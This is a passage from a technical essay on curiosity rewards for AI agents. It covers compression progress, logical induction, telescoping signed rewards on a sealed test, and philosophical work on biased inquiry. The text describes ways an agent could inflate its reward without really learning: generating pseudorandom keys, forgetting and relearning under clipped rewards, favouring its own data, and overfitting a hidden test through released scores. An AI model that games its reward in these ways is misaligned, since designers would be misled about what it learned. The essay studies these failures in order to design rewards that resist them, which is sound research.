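More computing power would remove the inflation, but an exact reasoner rewarded for reducing its uncertainty could still gain 128 bits from every new key. It would really learn the key, but that information is useless, because the key decrypts only a row of 1s and doesn't help to predict the next stream. A thousand devices would supply 128,000 bits. The agent's initial uncertainty limits what it can gain from a fixed set of questions, but here the agent keeps creating new ones. This reasoner doesn't even need the cipher, since it could gain as much by having a machine toss 128 coins in a closed box and then opening the box. The knowledge-seeker KL-KSA would gain nothing from opening the box once it knew how the machine worked, because the tosses would then be only noise.

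### Three possible answers

*Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) reports and analyses a similar objection that Steve Rayhawk made in 2009. In Rayhawk's version, an agent records 2ⁿ bits from a pseudorandom number generator, which stretches a random seed of n bits into a long sequence. The agent then looks up the seed and stores that instead. This saves nearly 2ⁿ bits, and the agent can make n arbitrarily large.

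Looks shows that the saving depends on the agent's penalty for computing time. If there is no penalty, the compressor can store a short piece of the sequence along with a program that tries every seed until one reproduces that piece. This takes about n bits, so learning the seed saves nothing. Compression progress then has an advantage over a reward for reduced uncertainty, because a compressor with unlimited computing time would get no reward from either the cipher or the box of coins.

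Schmidhuber also suggested a measure that adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so halving the time lowers the total by one bit. Looks estimates that the seed would then save only about log n bits, because trying every seed takes only about n times as long as writing out the 2ⁿ bits. The saving is larger for Yudkowsky's device, because writing out a million bits takes far less time than trying 2¹²⁸ keys. A program that searches for the 128-bit key would need about 128 bits for storage and up to 135 for time, or 263 in total. A program that already has the key needs 128 bits for storage and about 20 for time. The key therefore saves a little over 100 bits, which is close to what the exact Bayesian could gain from it.

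As Looks acknowledges, none of this protects the agents Schmidhuber had in mind, which have limited computing power and could never try 2¹²⁸ keys. Looks therefore proposes weighting compression progress by the importance of the data, with zero weight for pseudorandom sequences and positive weight for books and images of faces. The right weights would solve both problems, but the designer would have to decide in advance what is worth learning. If the weights depended only on the kind of data, the agent could encrypt a book it had already read. In the 2016 talk, Yudkowsky called this pattern the "nearest unblocked strategy", in which a designer penalises one bad option and the agent moves to the most similar option that escapes the penalty.

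Schmidhuber returned to the subject with Vincent Herrmann in two 2026 papers. *Position* argues that existing measures of progress come too late, because an agent has to decide what to study before it knows how much it will learn. It defines interestingness as expected future compression progress and considers whether past progress can predict it. The longer paper, *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, proves that the best predictor is how recently the last breakthrough came. Under two standard assumptions about which data are likely, the chance of another breakthrough falls exponentially with the time since the last one. Under a third assumption, which penalises long computations, that chance is practically zero from the start. Herrmann and Schmidhuber also ran about 2.5 billion small programs on three simple computing systems and found the same general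 pattern.

Neither paper addresses the encryption objection, and the theory does not answer it. Herrmann and Schmidhuber measure progress by the length of the shortest program that produces the data within a given time, whether or not anyone could find that program. For the encrypted stream, the shortest program is fast and already contains the key. In theory, the stream was always compressible to a little over 128 bits, so revealing the key does not change the measured progress. Without the key, a real compressor still needs a million bits. Herrmann and Schmidhuber think it reasonable to assume that a well-calibrated system stays close to the theoretical limit, but a good cipher makes that impossible.

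Their practical advice could make the problem worse. They recommend paying attention to whatever has produced progress most recently, and a device that reveals a new key every hour will always have produced some recently. They also regard an object as most interesting when it helps shorten the description of what the agent has already stored, as the key does. *Position* does warn that synthetic data may bring some initial progress and then no more. That describes a single encrypted stream well, but the agent can always order another and make progress again.

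### Learning by thinking

A compressor with enough time could find the key without any new evidence, by trying one key after another. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, distinguish two reasons why someone might not know what a computer will output. She may not know its input, which could depend on a coin toss she did not see, so she needs an observation. Or she may know the input and the program but not have had time to work out the result, in which case she only needs to think.

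Standard probability theory does not allow the second kind of uncertainty. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Every mathematical truth follows from 1 + 1 = 2, so an exact Bayesian must be at least as sure of the 87,653rd digit of π as of that sum. A limited reasoner might reasonably assign a probability of 0.1 to the digit being 7. When it calculates the digit, that probability moves to 0 or 1 and the entropy falls by 0.47 bits, although the reasoner has observed nothing new.

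If a reasoner gives a claim probability 0.1 and expects further thought to move that to 1 a tenth of the time and to 0 otherwise, its average later belief is still 0.1, so conservation of expected evidence holds for thinking as well as for observing. But Bayes' rule does not guarantee this for a limited reasoner, which could predictably convince itself of a claim by looking only for arguments in favour of it.

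Garrabrant and colleagues found a condition that rules out such drift in the long run. They treat the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical claim pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. If the reasoner gives the claim a probability of 0.4, anyone can buy or sell the share for 40 cents. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader using a reasonably fast program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. They give an algorithm that meets this condition.

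One consequence is a theorem called "no expected net update". Let φₙ be the claim under consideration on day n, Pₙ the reasoner's probabilities on that day, Eₙ its expectation on that day, and f(n) a later day. Then, for any list of claims that a fast program can generate,

Pₙ(φₙ) − Eₙ[P_f(n)(φₙ)] → 0 as n grows

So the reasoner's present belief approaches the average of what it expects to believe after more thought. To see why, suppose a share costs 40 cents today but the reasoner expects its later price to average 60 cents. A trader can buy the share and sell, for 60 cents, a promise to pay the share's later price. She can then keep the promise by selling the share at that price, so she makes 20 cents whatever the price is. If such gaps kept appearing, her profits would have no limit.

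The theorem restores conservation of expected evidence only in the long run. It doesn't limit the error on any given day, and Garrabrant and colleagues say the known bounds on how fast their algorithm improves are poor. The algorithm also uses resources inefficiently and does not choose what to think about, so it is not a practical design for a curious agent.

Even perfect conservation at every step would not make the measured gain equal to the information received. For example, a logical inductor that has not yet had time to calculate a million particular digits of π learns to give each possible value of each digit a probability of about 0.1. It can expect no change in these probabilities, on average, from calculating a digit. Yet each calculation removes about 3.3 bits of uncertainty, or about 3.3 million bits in total. An exact Bayesian would have been certain of these digits from the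 start. A limited agent rewarded for reducing its own uncertainty could therefore keep collecting reward by calculating digits of π, without building a device or observing the world.

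## Forgetting, relearning and small steps in adding up the reward

An agent that calculates digits of π or builds encryption devices never runs out of reward, because it can always raise another question. A designer can prevent this by choosing the test questions in advance, hiding them from the agent, and rewarding only improvement on them. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, prove that the agent then cannot collect more reward than it has really improved, however long it runs. (Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it.)

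The proof depends on how the rewards for separate updates add up, and small changes to the reward break it. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) shows that, even for an exact Bayesian, some rewards for changes in belief make several small updates worth more in total than one complete answer.

### Rewards that cancel

Let L₀ be the model's average loss on the hidden test before training, and Lₜ its loss after update t. The reward for an update is the loss before it minus the loss after it, so it is negative when the loss rises. After three updates, the total is

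(L₀ − L₁) + (L₁ − L₂) + (L₂ − L₃) = L₀ − L₃

The rewards form a telescoping sum, in which each loss between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. However many updates there are, the total is the first loss, L₀, minus the last. If the loss falls from 1.0 to 0.6, climbs to 0.8 and then falls to 0.5, the agent receives 0.4, −0.2 and 0.3. These add up to 0.5, the agent's overall improvement. The total still equals the first loss minus the last if the agent chooses its own training data, or forgets and relearns as often as it likes. Since log loss cannot be negative, the total can never exceed L₀.

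Agents trained by trial and error usually discount later rewards, multiplying each by a factor γ below 1 for every step of delay. The rewards then no longer cancel exactly, but the total is L₀ minus a weighted average of all the later losses, with the earliest weighted most. An agent therefore does best by improving early and keeping what it has learned. Viteri and colleagues use the same rearrangement for information gain.

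Random data cannot supply endless reward either, because the expected log loss cannot fall below the entropy of the true answers. Suppose each square of a test grid shows one of ten colours at random, which gives an entropy of 3.32 bits per square. A model that starts with a loss of 4 bits per square can earn at most 0.68 bits per square, by learning that the colours are equally likely. In contrast, a reward for prediction error would continue indefinitely, averaging 3.32 bits per square.

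### A test set of limited size

So far, L has been the average loss over everything the test is meant to represent. In practice, the designer has only n examples, and the loss on those examples may differ from the true average. Suppose the difference is at most Δ for every model that the agent could reach. The losses in the middle still cancel, so the error enters only at the ends. At worst, the first measured loss is too high by Δ and the last is too low by Δ, and therefore

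total measured reward ≤ true improvement + 2Δ

The extra 2Δ does not grow with the number of updates. Its size depends on how many models the agent could reach. If there are N of them, all fixed before the designer draws the test examples, and the loss always lies between 0 and R, then with probability at least 1 − δ

Δ ≤ R √[ln(2N/δ) / 2n]

Mittal and Gupta measure loss in natural logarithms and count any probability below 0.01 as 0.01, which makes R about 4.6. With 1,000 possible models, 512 test examples and 95% confidence, the formula gives a Δ of 0.47, so the agent might collect up to 0.94 in reward without improving. A hundred times as many examples would reduce this maximum to 0.09. When Mittal and Gupta measured the largest deviation across finite families of models, it shrank in proportion to n^−0.527, close to the square-root rate in the formula, although the formula overstates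 the size of the deviation. They also checked the telescoping argument, the 2Δ bound and the entropy floor with the proof checker Lean.

### Clipped rewards

A designer may want to clip negative rewards to zero, perhaps to avoid discouraging the agent from experimenting. In an earlier example, clipping about doubled an exact Bayesian's average reward for one test. If the model can forget, clipping removes the limit on its total reward.

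Suppose a model's loss alternates between 1.0 and 0.6 because each round of training on new material overwrites the old. With signed rewards, the model earns 0.4 when it relearns and is penalized 0.4 when it forgets. If negative rewards are clipped to zero, it still earns 0.4 each time it relearns but is not penalized for forgetting. After 100 cycles, the clipped rewards add up to 40, even though the loss is back at 1.0.

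Mittal and Gupta moved a model back and forth between two states in this way. The signed rewards added up to −0.07, so the model had become slightly worse, while the clipped rewards added up to 1.42. Clipping raised the total in all 20 runs, by an average of 1.49. Because Mittal and Gupta imposed the cycle, the result confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show how readily an agent would discover the trick.

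### Scoring on the agent's own data

Signed rewards cancel only if the designer scores every update on the same test. Suppose an agent learns French and German vocabulary, and studying either language lowers its loss on that language from 1.0 to 0.6 while raising its loss on the other from 0.6 to 1.0. If the designer tests it on whatever it has just studied, it earns 0.4 every time it switches, even though its average loss over both languages stays at 0.8. The agent never receives a negative reward because the designer never tests it on the language it is forgetting.

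Mittal and Gupta compared scores on the agent's own data with scores on a hidden test as they increased the bias in the data. At the two lower levels of bias, progress measured on the agent's own data was 29 to 30, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 on the hidden test, a roughly 40-fold overstatement. At the highest level, progress on the hidden test was slightly negative.

Schmidhuber's compression progress has a version of this weakness. The history grows between updates, so the rewards need not telescope. Viteri and colleagues construct an extreme case in which a compressor with unlimited computing power stores a model of the history and a program that reconstructs the history from the model, and tries to minimise their combined length. In their chosen description language, a one-bit instruction copies out the model, so the shortest solution is to use the entire history as the model. Each new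 observation makes the old model out of date, and replacing it saves at least one bit. The agent therefore earns reward at every update, whatever it observes, and the total is infinite. In another language they constructed, the agent earns nothing after the first update. A designer therefore cannot assume that total compression progress is limited without examining the language.

### Learning the test

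A fixed test fails if the agent learns its answers. Mittal and Gupta trained a model directly on a test set of 24 examples. Its loss fell by 2.39 on those examples but rose by 1.50 on fresh ones. This is consistent with the 2Δ bound, because a model that can fit any 24 answers can have a very low loss on the test set and a high loss elsewhere. Δ is then large, and the bound permits a large error.

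An agent can overfit a test without seeing the questions if it sees enough scores. In another experiment, an attacker proposed changes to a model and used only the released scores to decide what to try next. After 8,000 queries to a test set of 200 examples, the measured improvement exceeded the improvement on fresh examples by 3.24. The formula gives a threshold of 1.64 for 2Δ with 200 examples and 8,000 models at 95% confidence, but it assumes the models are fixed in advance. The attacker's choices depended on earlier scores, so it could have reached far more than 8,000 models.

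Changing how the designer released the scores kept the attack below the threshold. Drawing a fresh sample of examples for each score reduced the excess to 1.37. The excess disappeared when the designer rounded the scores, gave only a single score at the end, or used the Ladder method, which announces a new score only when it clearly beats the previous best. However, rewarding every update means releasing a stream of scores, which rules out a single final score, and rounding may hide the small improvements that the agent needs to learn from. A larger test set avoids this trade-off. The attack succeeded in all 20 runs with up to 800 examples and in none with 3,200 or more. It also stayed below the threshold in Mittal and Gupta's 12 further runs on full grids, where the test set was large relative to the number of queries.

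The bound is much harder to use with large neural networks. A network with a million 32-bit parameters has 2^32,000,000 possible settings. If each counts as a separate model, the formula requires about 24 billion test examples to bring Δ down to 0.1. The same argument works with less crude measures of how flexible a class of models is. But Mittal and Gupta acknowledge that the bound gives no useful limit if a network could memorise the test set. The designer then has to rely on keeping the test secret and releasing few scores.

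Keeping the test secret does not ensure that it measures what matters to the system's users. Mittal and Gupta point out that their guarantee covers improvement on the chosen test, which may leave out some of those things.

### A comparison with other curiosity rewards

The theorem limits false reward, but it does not show that an agent will learn more by following the signed reward. Mittal and Gupta tested this with puzzles in the style of ARC, in which a hidden rule transforms one coloured grid into another. Their generator can produce any number of examples of each rule. They used 24 families of learnable puzzles and 8 families of random grids. Over 5,000 training steps, a scheduler chose which family the model practised, favouring those that had earned the most reward. The scheduler was the same for every curiosity reward.

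Among the alternatives, random network distillation (RND) gives a higher reward for inputs on which one network fails to predict the output of another, randomly initialised network. This tends to happen with unfamiliar inputs. The Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) also rewards prediction error, but measures it on features that help to infer the agent's actions. The table shows means and standard deviations over 20 runs.

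| Way of choosing puzzles | Accuracy on active cells | Share of practice spent on noise |
|---|---|---|
| Signed progress on hidden test | 0.387 ± 0.006 | 21.9% |
| Prediction error | 0.338 ± 0.026 | 50.4% |
| RND | 0.371 ± 0.004 | 25.1% |
| ICM | 0.347 ± 0.009 | 17.9% |
| Uniformly at random | 0.376 ± 0.005 | 25.0% |
| Each family in turn | 0.371 ± 0.006 | 25.0% |
| Learnable puzzles only | 0.391 ± 0.005 | 0% |

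Prediction error led the model to spend half its practice on noise, as expected from the entropy floor. Signed progress gave the highest accuracy of any method without advance information about which puzzles were learnable, but it beat random choice by only about one percentage point. It beat RND in 17 of the 20 runs.

Mittal and Gupta consider the reduced practice on noise the more robust advantage. The 21.9% of practice spent on noise is much less than with prediction error, but only slightly less than the 25% expected from random choice, since noise made up a quarter of the families. ICM spent even less time on noise and still learned less, so avoiding noise was not enough. Unlike the other curiosity rewards, the signed reward also had the advantage of a hidden test with known answers. The experiment supports the signed reward as a reasonable guide to practice, but the main reason to use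 it is the limit on false reward.

### Several small updates or one complete answer

Many curiosity rewards use no hidden test and depend only on how the agent's beliefs change. The next agents are exact Bayesians, so they neither forget nor misjudge their evidence. Even so, rewarding them for how far their beliefs move can favour the less informative option.

Suppose an agent gives "yes" a probability of 0.5. It can learn the answer immediately, which moves its belief by 0.5 either way. Or it can make two weaker observations. The first moves its belief by 0.25, to either 0.75 or 0.25. The second moves it to 0.95 or 0.05. By conservation of expected evidence, an agent at 0.75 must reach 0.95 with probability 7/9 and 0.05 with probability 2/9, since only those probabilities give an average of 0.75. The expected second movement is therefore 7/9 × 0.20 + 2/9 × 0.70, or about 0.31. By symmetry,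 it is the same for an agent at 0.25.

| Expected total | Complete answer at once | Two weaker observations |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute movement | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Squared movement | 0.25 | 0.2025 |
| Fall in p(1 − p) | 0.25 | 0.2025 |
| Fall in entropy | 1 bit | 0.71 bits |

An agent rewarded for absolute movement in its belief prefers the two weaker observations, although they leave it with a 5% chance of being wrong. The extra reward comes from reversals. If the belief goes from 0.5 to 0.75 and then to 0.05, the agent receives a reward of 0.95 for a net change of 0.45.

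Smaller steps make the problem worse. If each piece of evidence moves the belief up or down by 0.01, it takes 2,500 steps on average to reach certainty. The absolute movement then adds up to 25, 50 times the reward for learning the same answer at once. Augenblick and Rabin note that with small enough steps, the total can almost always exceed any chosen value.

Viteri and colleagues compare four belief rewards in an environment with 16 equally likely worlds, each described by four bits. At the start, the agent makes an irreversible choice between learning all four bits at once and learning three of them one at a time without ever learning the fourth. The information reward is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the new belief from the old one. The Brier reward is the sum of the squared changes in each world's probability, and the absolute reward is the sum of the sizes of those changes. The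 Hellinger reward squares the changes in the square roots of the probabilities. The absolute and Hellinger rewards come from the 2013 paper that introduced KL-KSA.

| Reward | Four bits at once | Three bits, one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 4 bits | 3 bits |
| Brier | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Hellinger | 1.50 | 1.76 |
| Absolute | 1.88 | 3.00 |

When the agent learns everything at once, the absolute reward is 15/8, because the true world's probability rises by 15/16 and the others fall by 15/16 in total. When it learns one bit, the reward is 1, because half the remaining worlds disappear and the probabilities of the others double. The second and third bits also give a reward of 1 each, because the probabilities always add up to 1 however few worlds remain. The absolute and Hellinger rewards both lead the agent to choose the three bits, even with a discount factor as low as 0.9, so it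 can only guess the fourth.

### Why squared movement gives the right total

The squared-movement row in the first of these two tables matches the fall in p(1 − p) exactly, which is the equality behind Augenblick and Rabin's test of rational beliefs. To prove it, let p be the belief before an observation and p′ the belief after it. Multiplying out the terms shows that

(p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)] = (2p − 1)(p − p′)

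The agent knows p before it observes, and conservation of expected evidence makes the average of p′ equal to p. The right side therefore averages zero, so expected squared movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty at every step. When the steps are added up, the intermediate uncertainties cancel, so the expected total depends only on where the agent starts and how uncertain it is at the end. The 2,500 steps of 0.01 give a total squared movement of 0.25, the same as one jump from 0.5 to certainty.

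The same argument connects entropy to Kullback-Leibler divergence. Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, generalise it to any measure of uncertainty that is zero at certainty and concave, meaning that its graph never curves upwards. Each such measure has a matching measure of movement that is never negative and whose expected value equals the expected fall in uncertainty. No ordinary measure of distance can play this role, because by definition a detour is never shorter than the direct route, so moving in stages can only add to the total.

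Frankel and Kamenica apply this to a buyer who pays a seller for information over two periods. If the payment is the distance the buyer's belief moves, the seller has no reason to hold back a result he has already seen. But before he looks, he can earn more by splitting one informative observation into two weaker ones. Only the matched measures never reward delay, and they leave the seller indifferent about timing, so any payment that sometimes strictly rewards promptness will at other times reward delay. An audience can also want delay. *Suspense and Surprise* (Ely, Frankel and Kamenica, 2015) defines surprise by the distance between successive beliefs and analyses how mystery novels and game shows can release information to maximise it.

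The matched measures also offer an alternative to clipping. In the earlier example of an agent that starts at 0.9 and uses a test that is right 80% of the time, the clipped entropy reward averaged 0.214 bits. A Kullback-Leibler reward is never negative. In this example it would be 0.058 bits for a positive result and 0.237 bits for a negative one, with an average of 0.105 bits, which equals the information in the test.

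This works only while conservation of expected evidence holds. Suppose an agent's belief swings between 0.5 and 0.9 because it keeps forgetting and relearning the same evidence. A signed entropy reward sums to zero over each cycle, but the Kullback-Leibler reward is 0.53 bits on the way up and 0.74 on the way down, so the agent gains 1.27 bits per cycle. Squared movement has the same weakness, and would have over-rewarded the human forecasters in Augenblick and Rabin's data by about 20%. For an agent that may not update exactly, rewarding the signed fall in uncertainty is safer than rewarding movement, although false confidence can still inflate the reward.

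### Equal totals for unequal learning

A telescoping reward depends only on the start and the end, so it can also be the same for routes that differ in useful ways. Viteri and colleagues illustrate this with an alarm that either rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. The agent assigns a probability of one half to the alarm never ringing, and considers each successive delay half as likely as the one before. At the start, it can inspect the machine and learn whether the alarm will ever ring, or play with a display that shows random digits. Whichever it chooses, it will hear the alarm if it rings.

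Without discounting, both choices earn the same total information reward of 2 bits, which is the agent's entire initial uncertainty. An agent that skips the inspection becomes steadily more confident as the silence continues, and its average uncertainty approaches zero. But an alarm could still come later, so the agent never has the definite answer that inspection would give. The total Brier reward is also the same for both choices. With any discounting, or a fixed deadline, both rewards are higher for inspection because it supplies the information earlier. The absolute and Hellinger rewards are higher for inspection even without discounting, so their sensitivity to the route the agent's beliefs take is an advantage here.

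The tie requires infinitely many possible delays. Viteri and colleagues count one way of acting as strictly better than another if its records can be used to simulate, as closely as desired, what the other would have observed, but not vice versa. They prove that if there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent gives each a positive probability, the strictly better way always earns a higher total information or Brier reward.

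## Choosing what to observe, dropping evidence and leaving assumptions untested

The agent with the alarm could choose what to inspect, but then had to accept whatever it heard. An agent that runs its own experiments can also decide when to stop and which results to keep. Stopping at a favourable moment gives an exact Bayesian no unfair advantage in becoming confident, as long as it counts every result. Discarding results, however, produces false confidence. If the agent's hypotheses leave out the truth, it may also never run the experiment that would expose the mistake.

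### Stopping at a favourable moment

Suppose an agent gives a false hypothesis a probability of 0.5 and keeps experimenting until it is 95% confident in it, however long that takes. The chance that it ever reaches 95% is at most 1 in 19. The agent stops only when its odds have risen from 1:1 to at least 19:1, so by Bayes' rule each record of results that would make it stop is at least 19 times as probable if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. The probabilities of all these records add up to at most 1 if the hypothesis is true, so they add up to at most 1/19, or about 5.3%, if it is false.

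The argument holds for any stopping rule, even when the agent chooses each experiment based on earlier results. If a designer rewards the agent for reaching 95% confidence, the agent has a reason to stop as soon as it does, but an agent that stops at exactly 95% is still wrong only 5% of the time.

Salow's *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments* discusses a stopping rule that only seems to get round this. A coin is either fair or biased towards heads, and an inquirer tosses it until heads outnumber tails, which is bound to happen eventually. But a small lead for heads after many tosses can be evidence that the coin is fair. Suppose the biased coin lands heads 60% of the time, and the inquirer starts with a 0.5 probability that the coin is biased. If the first toss is heads, that probability rises to 0.55. If heads take the lead only on the 99th toss, it falls to 0.14, because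 a biased coin would rarely take so long. The probability has an 82% chance of rising, but the rises are small and the falls can be large, so the average is still 0.5.

When a hypothesis can be false in many ways, the limit of 1 in 19 applies to the average over all of them. Suppose an agent asks whether a coin favours heads or tails, and starts by treating every degree of bias as equally likely. If the coin favours tails very slightly, an agent that keeps flipping it for long enough is very likely to pass 95% confidence in heads at some point. The average stays within the limit because the agent gave very little probability to coins so close to fair.

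Salow cites a 1996 paper by Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, who used a principle close to conservation of expected evidence to express the idea that an agent cannot "reason to a foregone conclusion". The guarantee against such reasoning requires countable additivity, which means that the probability of an infinite list of mutually exclusive possibilities equals the sum of their probabilities. An agent that treats all positive whole numbers as equally likely violates this condition, since it must give each number probability 0 and all of them together probability 1.

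Suppose two boxes each contain such a number. The agent opens the left box and finds 7,000. It becomes certain that the right box holds a larger number, because it gives the first 7,000 numbers a total probability of zero. Any other number in the left box would have led it to the same conclusion. If it had opened the right box instead, it would have become certain that the left box held the larger number. The agent can therefore choose what to believe by choosing which box to open. The example is artificial, but statisticians do sometimes use "improper" priors that spread belief evenly over an infinite range.

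### Discarding the minority

An agent that selects results after seeing them has no such protection. Suppose it initially assigns probability 0.5 to each answer to a yes-or-no question, then receives five independent reports, each with a 60% chance of being right. It discards the reports in the minority as errors and updates on the rest as if it had received no others.

Each report multiplies the odds on the answer it supports by 1.5, and two opposing reports cancel. If the reports split 3 to 2, the correct confidence in the majority answer is the same as after a single report supporting it. The agent that drops the two minority reports is as confident as if it had received only three reports and all of them agreed.

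| Split of the reports | How often it happens | Confidence after dropping the minority | Confidence after counting all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 8.8% | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| 4 to 1 | 33.6% | 0.835 | 0.771 |
| 3 to 2 | 57.6% | 0.771 | 0.600 |
| Average | | 0.803 | 0.683 |

The majority is right 68.3% of the time, which matches the average confidence of an agent that counts every report. The agent that drops the minority reports has an average confidence of 80.3%. It measures a 0.29-bit reduction in its expected log loss, but the true reduction is only 0.07 bits. Counting all five reports would have lowered the loss by 0.13 bits, which is about twice the true reduction and less than half the measured one.

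The error grows when there are many weak reports. With 101 reports that are each right 52% of the time, the majority is right about 66% of the time. An agent that drops the minority always keeps at least 51 agreeing reports, so it is never less than 98% confident.

As with the agent that overrated its test, the average belief in "yes" stays at 0.5, so only scoring against reference answers would reveal the problem. The agent could correct it without recovering the discarded reports if it remembers that it received five and kept three, because it can then work out that the other two disagreed.

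### Whether a rational inquiry can be biased

Salow uses the same reasoning to argue that nobody can knowingly bias her own inquiry. The philosopher Derek Parfit suggested that someone who wants to believe in God could read books by believers and avoid books by atheists. Salow compares this person to a juror who has heard only the prosecution. The juror knew that the prosecutor would present incriminating facts, so hearing them should move her only if they are stronger or weaker than she expected. Likewise, a one-sided book can weaken its own case if its best arguments turn out to be poor. Salow accepts that Parfit's method might work in practice, since people usually give too little weight to how their evidence was selected, but it would work because the reader failed to use everything she knew.

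There may be an exception if evidence can include facts about the world, not just facts about how things appear. Suppose a woman wants to believe that her colleagues like her, and initially gives this a probability of 0.5. She asks a friend who knows the truth to paint a white wall red if they like her, and to shine a red light on it if they don't. Some philosophers hold that seeing a red wall in normal conditions gives a person the evidence that it is red, while seeing a white wall under red light gives her only the evidence that it looks red. On that view, she becomes certain that her colleagues like her if they do, and stays at 0.5 if they don't, so her average later belief is 0.75.

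Salow finds this conclusion absurd, and blames the assumption that her evidence differs in the two cases. If the wall is white, she lacks the evidence that it is red, but she cannot tell that she lacks it. This violates what Salow calls the access principle, that a person's evidence always settles what her evidence is and isn't. Salow proves that intentionally biased inquiry is impossible if the principle holds, assuming among other things that the inquirer forgets nothing and that there are finitely many bodies of evidence she might receive. Whenever the principle fails, someone can construct a biased inquiry.

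Conservation of expected evidence requires that the bodies of evidence an agent might receive do not overlap, and the access principle guarantees this. In the trick wall case they do overlap, because the agent's evidence under the red light is compatible with both a white wall and a red one.

Das (2023), in *The Value of Biased Information*, takes the other side and argues that rational inquiries can be biased. In his main example, a man is about to look at and smell a wall. He gives a probability of 0.99 to its being red and made of sandalwood, 0.005 to its being white under a red light but made of sandalwood, and 0.005 to its being red but made of ordinary wood with sandalwood perfume. He has ruled out a double deception. If he learns by sight or smell only what is true, there are three cases:

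| What the wall is | What he learns | His belief that it is red sandalwood |
|---|---|---|
| Red sandalwood | It is red and made of sandalwood | Rises from 0.99 to 1 |
| White sandalwood | It is made of sandalwood | Rises from 0.99 to 0.995 |
| Red ordinary wood | It is red | Rises from 0.99 to 0.995 |

His belief rises whatever happens, even though he applies Bayes' rule to true evidence each time. On average, under his original probabilities, he measures a gain of 0.080 bits, but his log loss falls by only 0.004 bits. An agent that updated only on how the wall looks and smells would learn nothing and measure no gain, because all three walls look and smell the same.

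Das uses this to argue against the principle that looking at free evidence never makes a decision worse. Suppose the man must choose between a bet that pays 1 if the wall is red sandalwood and a certain payment of 0.9925. Before looking, he prefers the certain payment, because the bet is worth 0.99 to him. After looking, he will take the bet in every case. His current probabilities make that the worse choice, so he should decide without looking. Good's proof does not apply, because it assumes that the possible bodies of evidence do not overlap.

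Das considers several ways to avoid this result and finds a problem with each. One is to restrict evidence to how things appear. An infant who sees a hand could then reasonably believe it is there only if she had grounds, before any experience, for thinking illusions unlikely. People can also misjudge appearances, as when someone briefly mistakes ice-cold water for scalding water. Another way is to adopt Miriam Schoenfield's rule of updating on the fact that one has received a certain body of evidence, which removes the bias. But a man in front of the white sandalwood wall would then become certain that it isn't red sandalwood, although he has learned only that it is sandalwood, and Das regards this as ignoring evidence.

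Salow acknowledges that the access principle is also hard to accept. If rational people can be wrong about anything in the world, and only truths can be evidence, then someone may reasonably mistake a falsehood for evidence.

Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, traces the problem to the demand that beliefs always fit present evidence. In the paper's example, one of three chests, red, green or blue, contains a treasure. The agent looks inside the red chest on Monday and the green one on Tuesday. If it sees the treasure, someone replaces that memory overnight with a false memory of an empty chest. Suppose only genuine memories count as evidence. If the treasure is in the blue chest, the agent genuinely remembers two empty chests and becomes almost certain of blue. Otherwise it has one genuine memory of an empty chest, and its belief in blue rises from 1/3 to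 1/2. The belief rises in every case, and its average doubles from 1/3 to about 2/3. Schwarz argues that an agent that knows about the tampering should keep its belief in each chest at 1/3.

What counts as a person's evidence is still disputed, but the designer of an artificial agent can choose what it updates on. If the agent updates on the camera's output, the possible outputs do not overlap and conservation of expected evidence holds. The agent then needs accurate probabilities for camera errors, just as the agent with the 60% test needed to know the test's reliability. Salow and Das agree that an agent's beliefs can drift in a predictable direction if it records "the wall is red" as a certainty whenever this is true but cannot tell when it has failed to do so.

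### When the true hypothesis is missing

An agent can keep every result and update exactly on it, yet still miss the truth if none of its hypotheses is true. *Learning to Outgrow a Theory* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows with two experiments how the search for information can leave such an error uncorrected.

In the agent's model, Experiment A measures an unknown quantity θ with random noise, and Experiment B gives zero plus the same kind of noise, whatever θ is. The agent is right about A, but its model omits a mechanism that makes B's results average Δ instead of zero.

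Let σ² be the variance of the noise and vₙ the variance of the agent's belief about θ after it has run A n times. The information about θ that it expects from running A again is

½ log₂(1 + vₙ/σ²)

The variance vₙ shrinks with each run of A but never reaches zero, so this gain is always positive. If vₙ starts out equal to σ², the first run has an expected gain of 0.5 bits, the tenth 0.07 bits and the hundredth 0.007 bits. In the agent's model, the result of B does not depend on θ, so the expected gain from B is exactly zero. A greedy agent, which always picks the experiment with the highest immediate gain, therefore runs A every time and never discovers Δ.

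The agent is calibrated about A, and it does learn what it claims to learn about θ. If Δ is twice the standard deviation of the noise, its predictions for B would lose 2.9 bits per observation more than necessary. But the agent never observes B, so its records contain no sign of this error, and a score on data it chose itself would not reflect it at all.

A little doubt would change the agent's behaviour. If it assigned a 1% probability to B's results averaging Δ, running B once would be worth about 0.027 bits, and the agent would switch to B after about 25 runs of A. But it can assign this probability only if it has thought of the mechanism. A group of candidate models has the same problem when they all leave out the same thing, because their predictions converge as the data accumulate and this looks like success.

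Ma and colleagues therefore have their system propose changes to its model along with experiments that would test them. A proposed change, or "edit", might add an outside force, a delay or a limit on how strongly something can respond. The system favours pairs of edits and experiments for which the current model would match the edited model's predictions poorly, even with its best-fitting parameters.

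The system has to use the same parameters for all the experiments. Suppose the current model gives two experiments the same unknown average, but their true averages differ by twice the standard deviation of the noise. The system can fit either experiment alone perfectly by setting the average to match what it observes. If it divides its observations equally between the two, even the best single average leaves a mismatch of 0.72 bits per observation.

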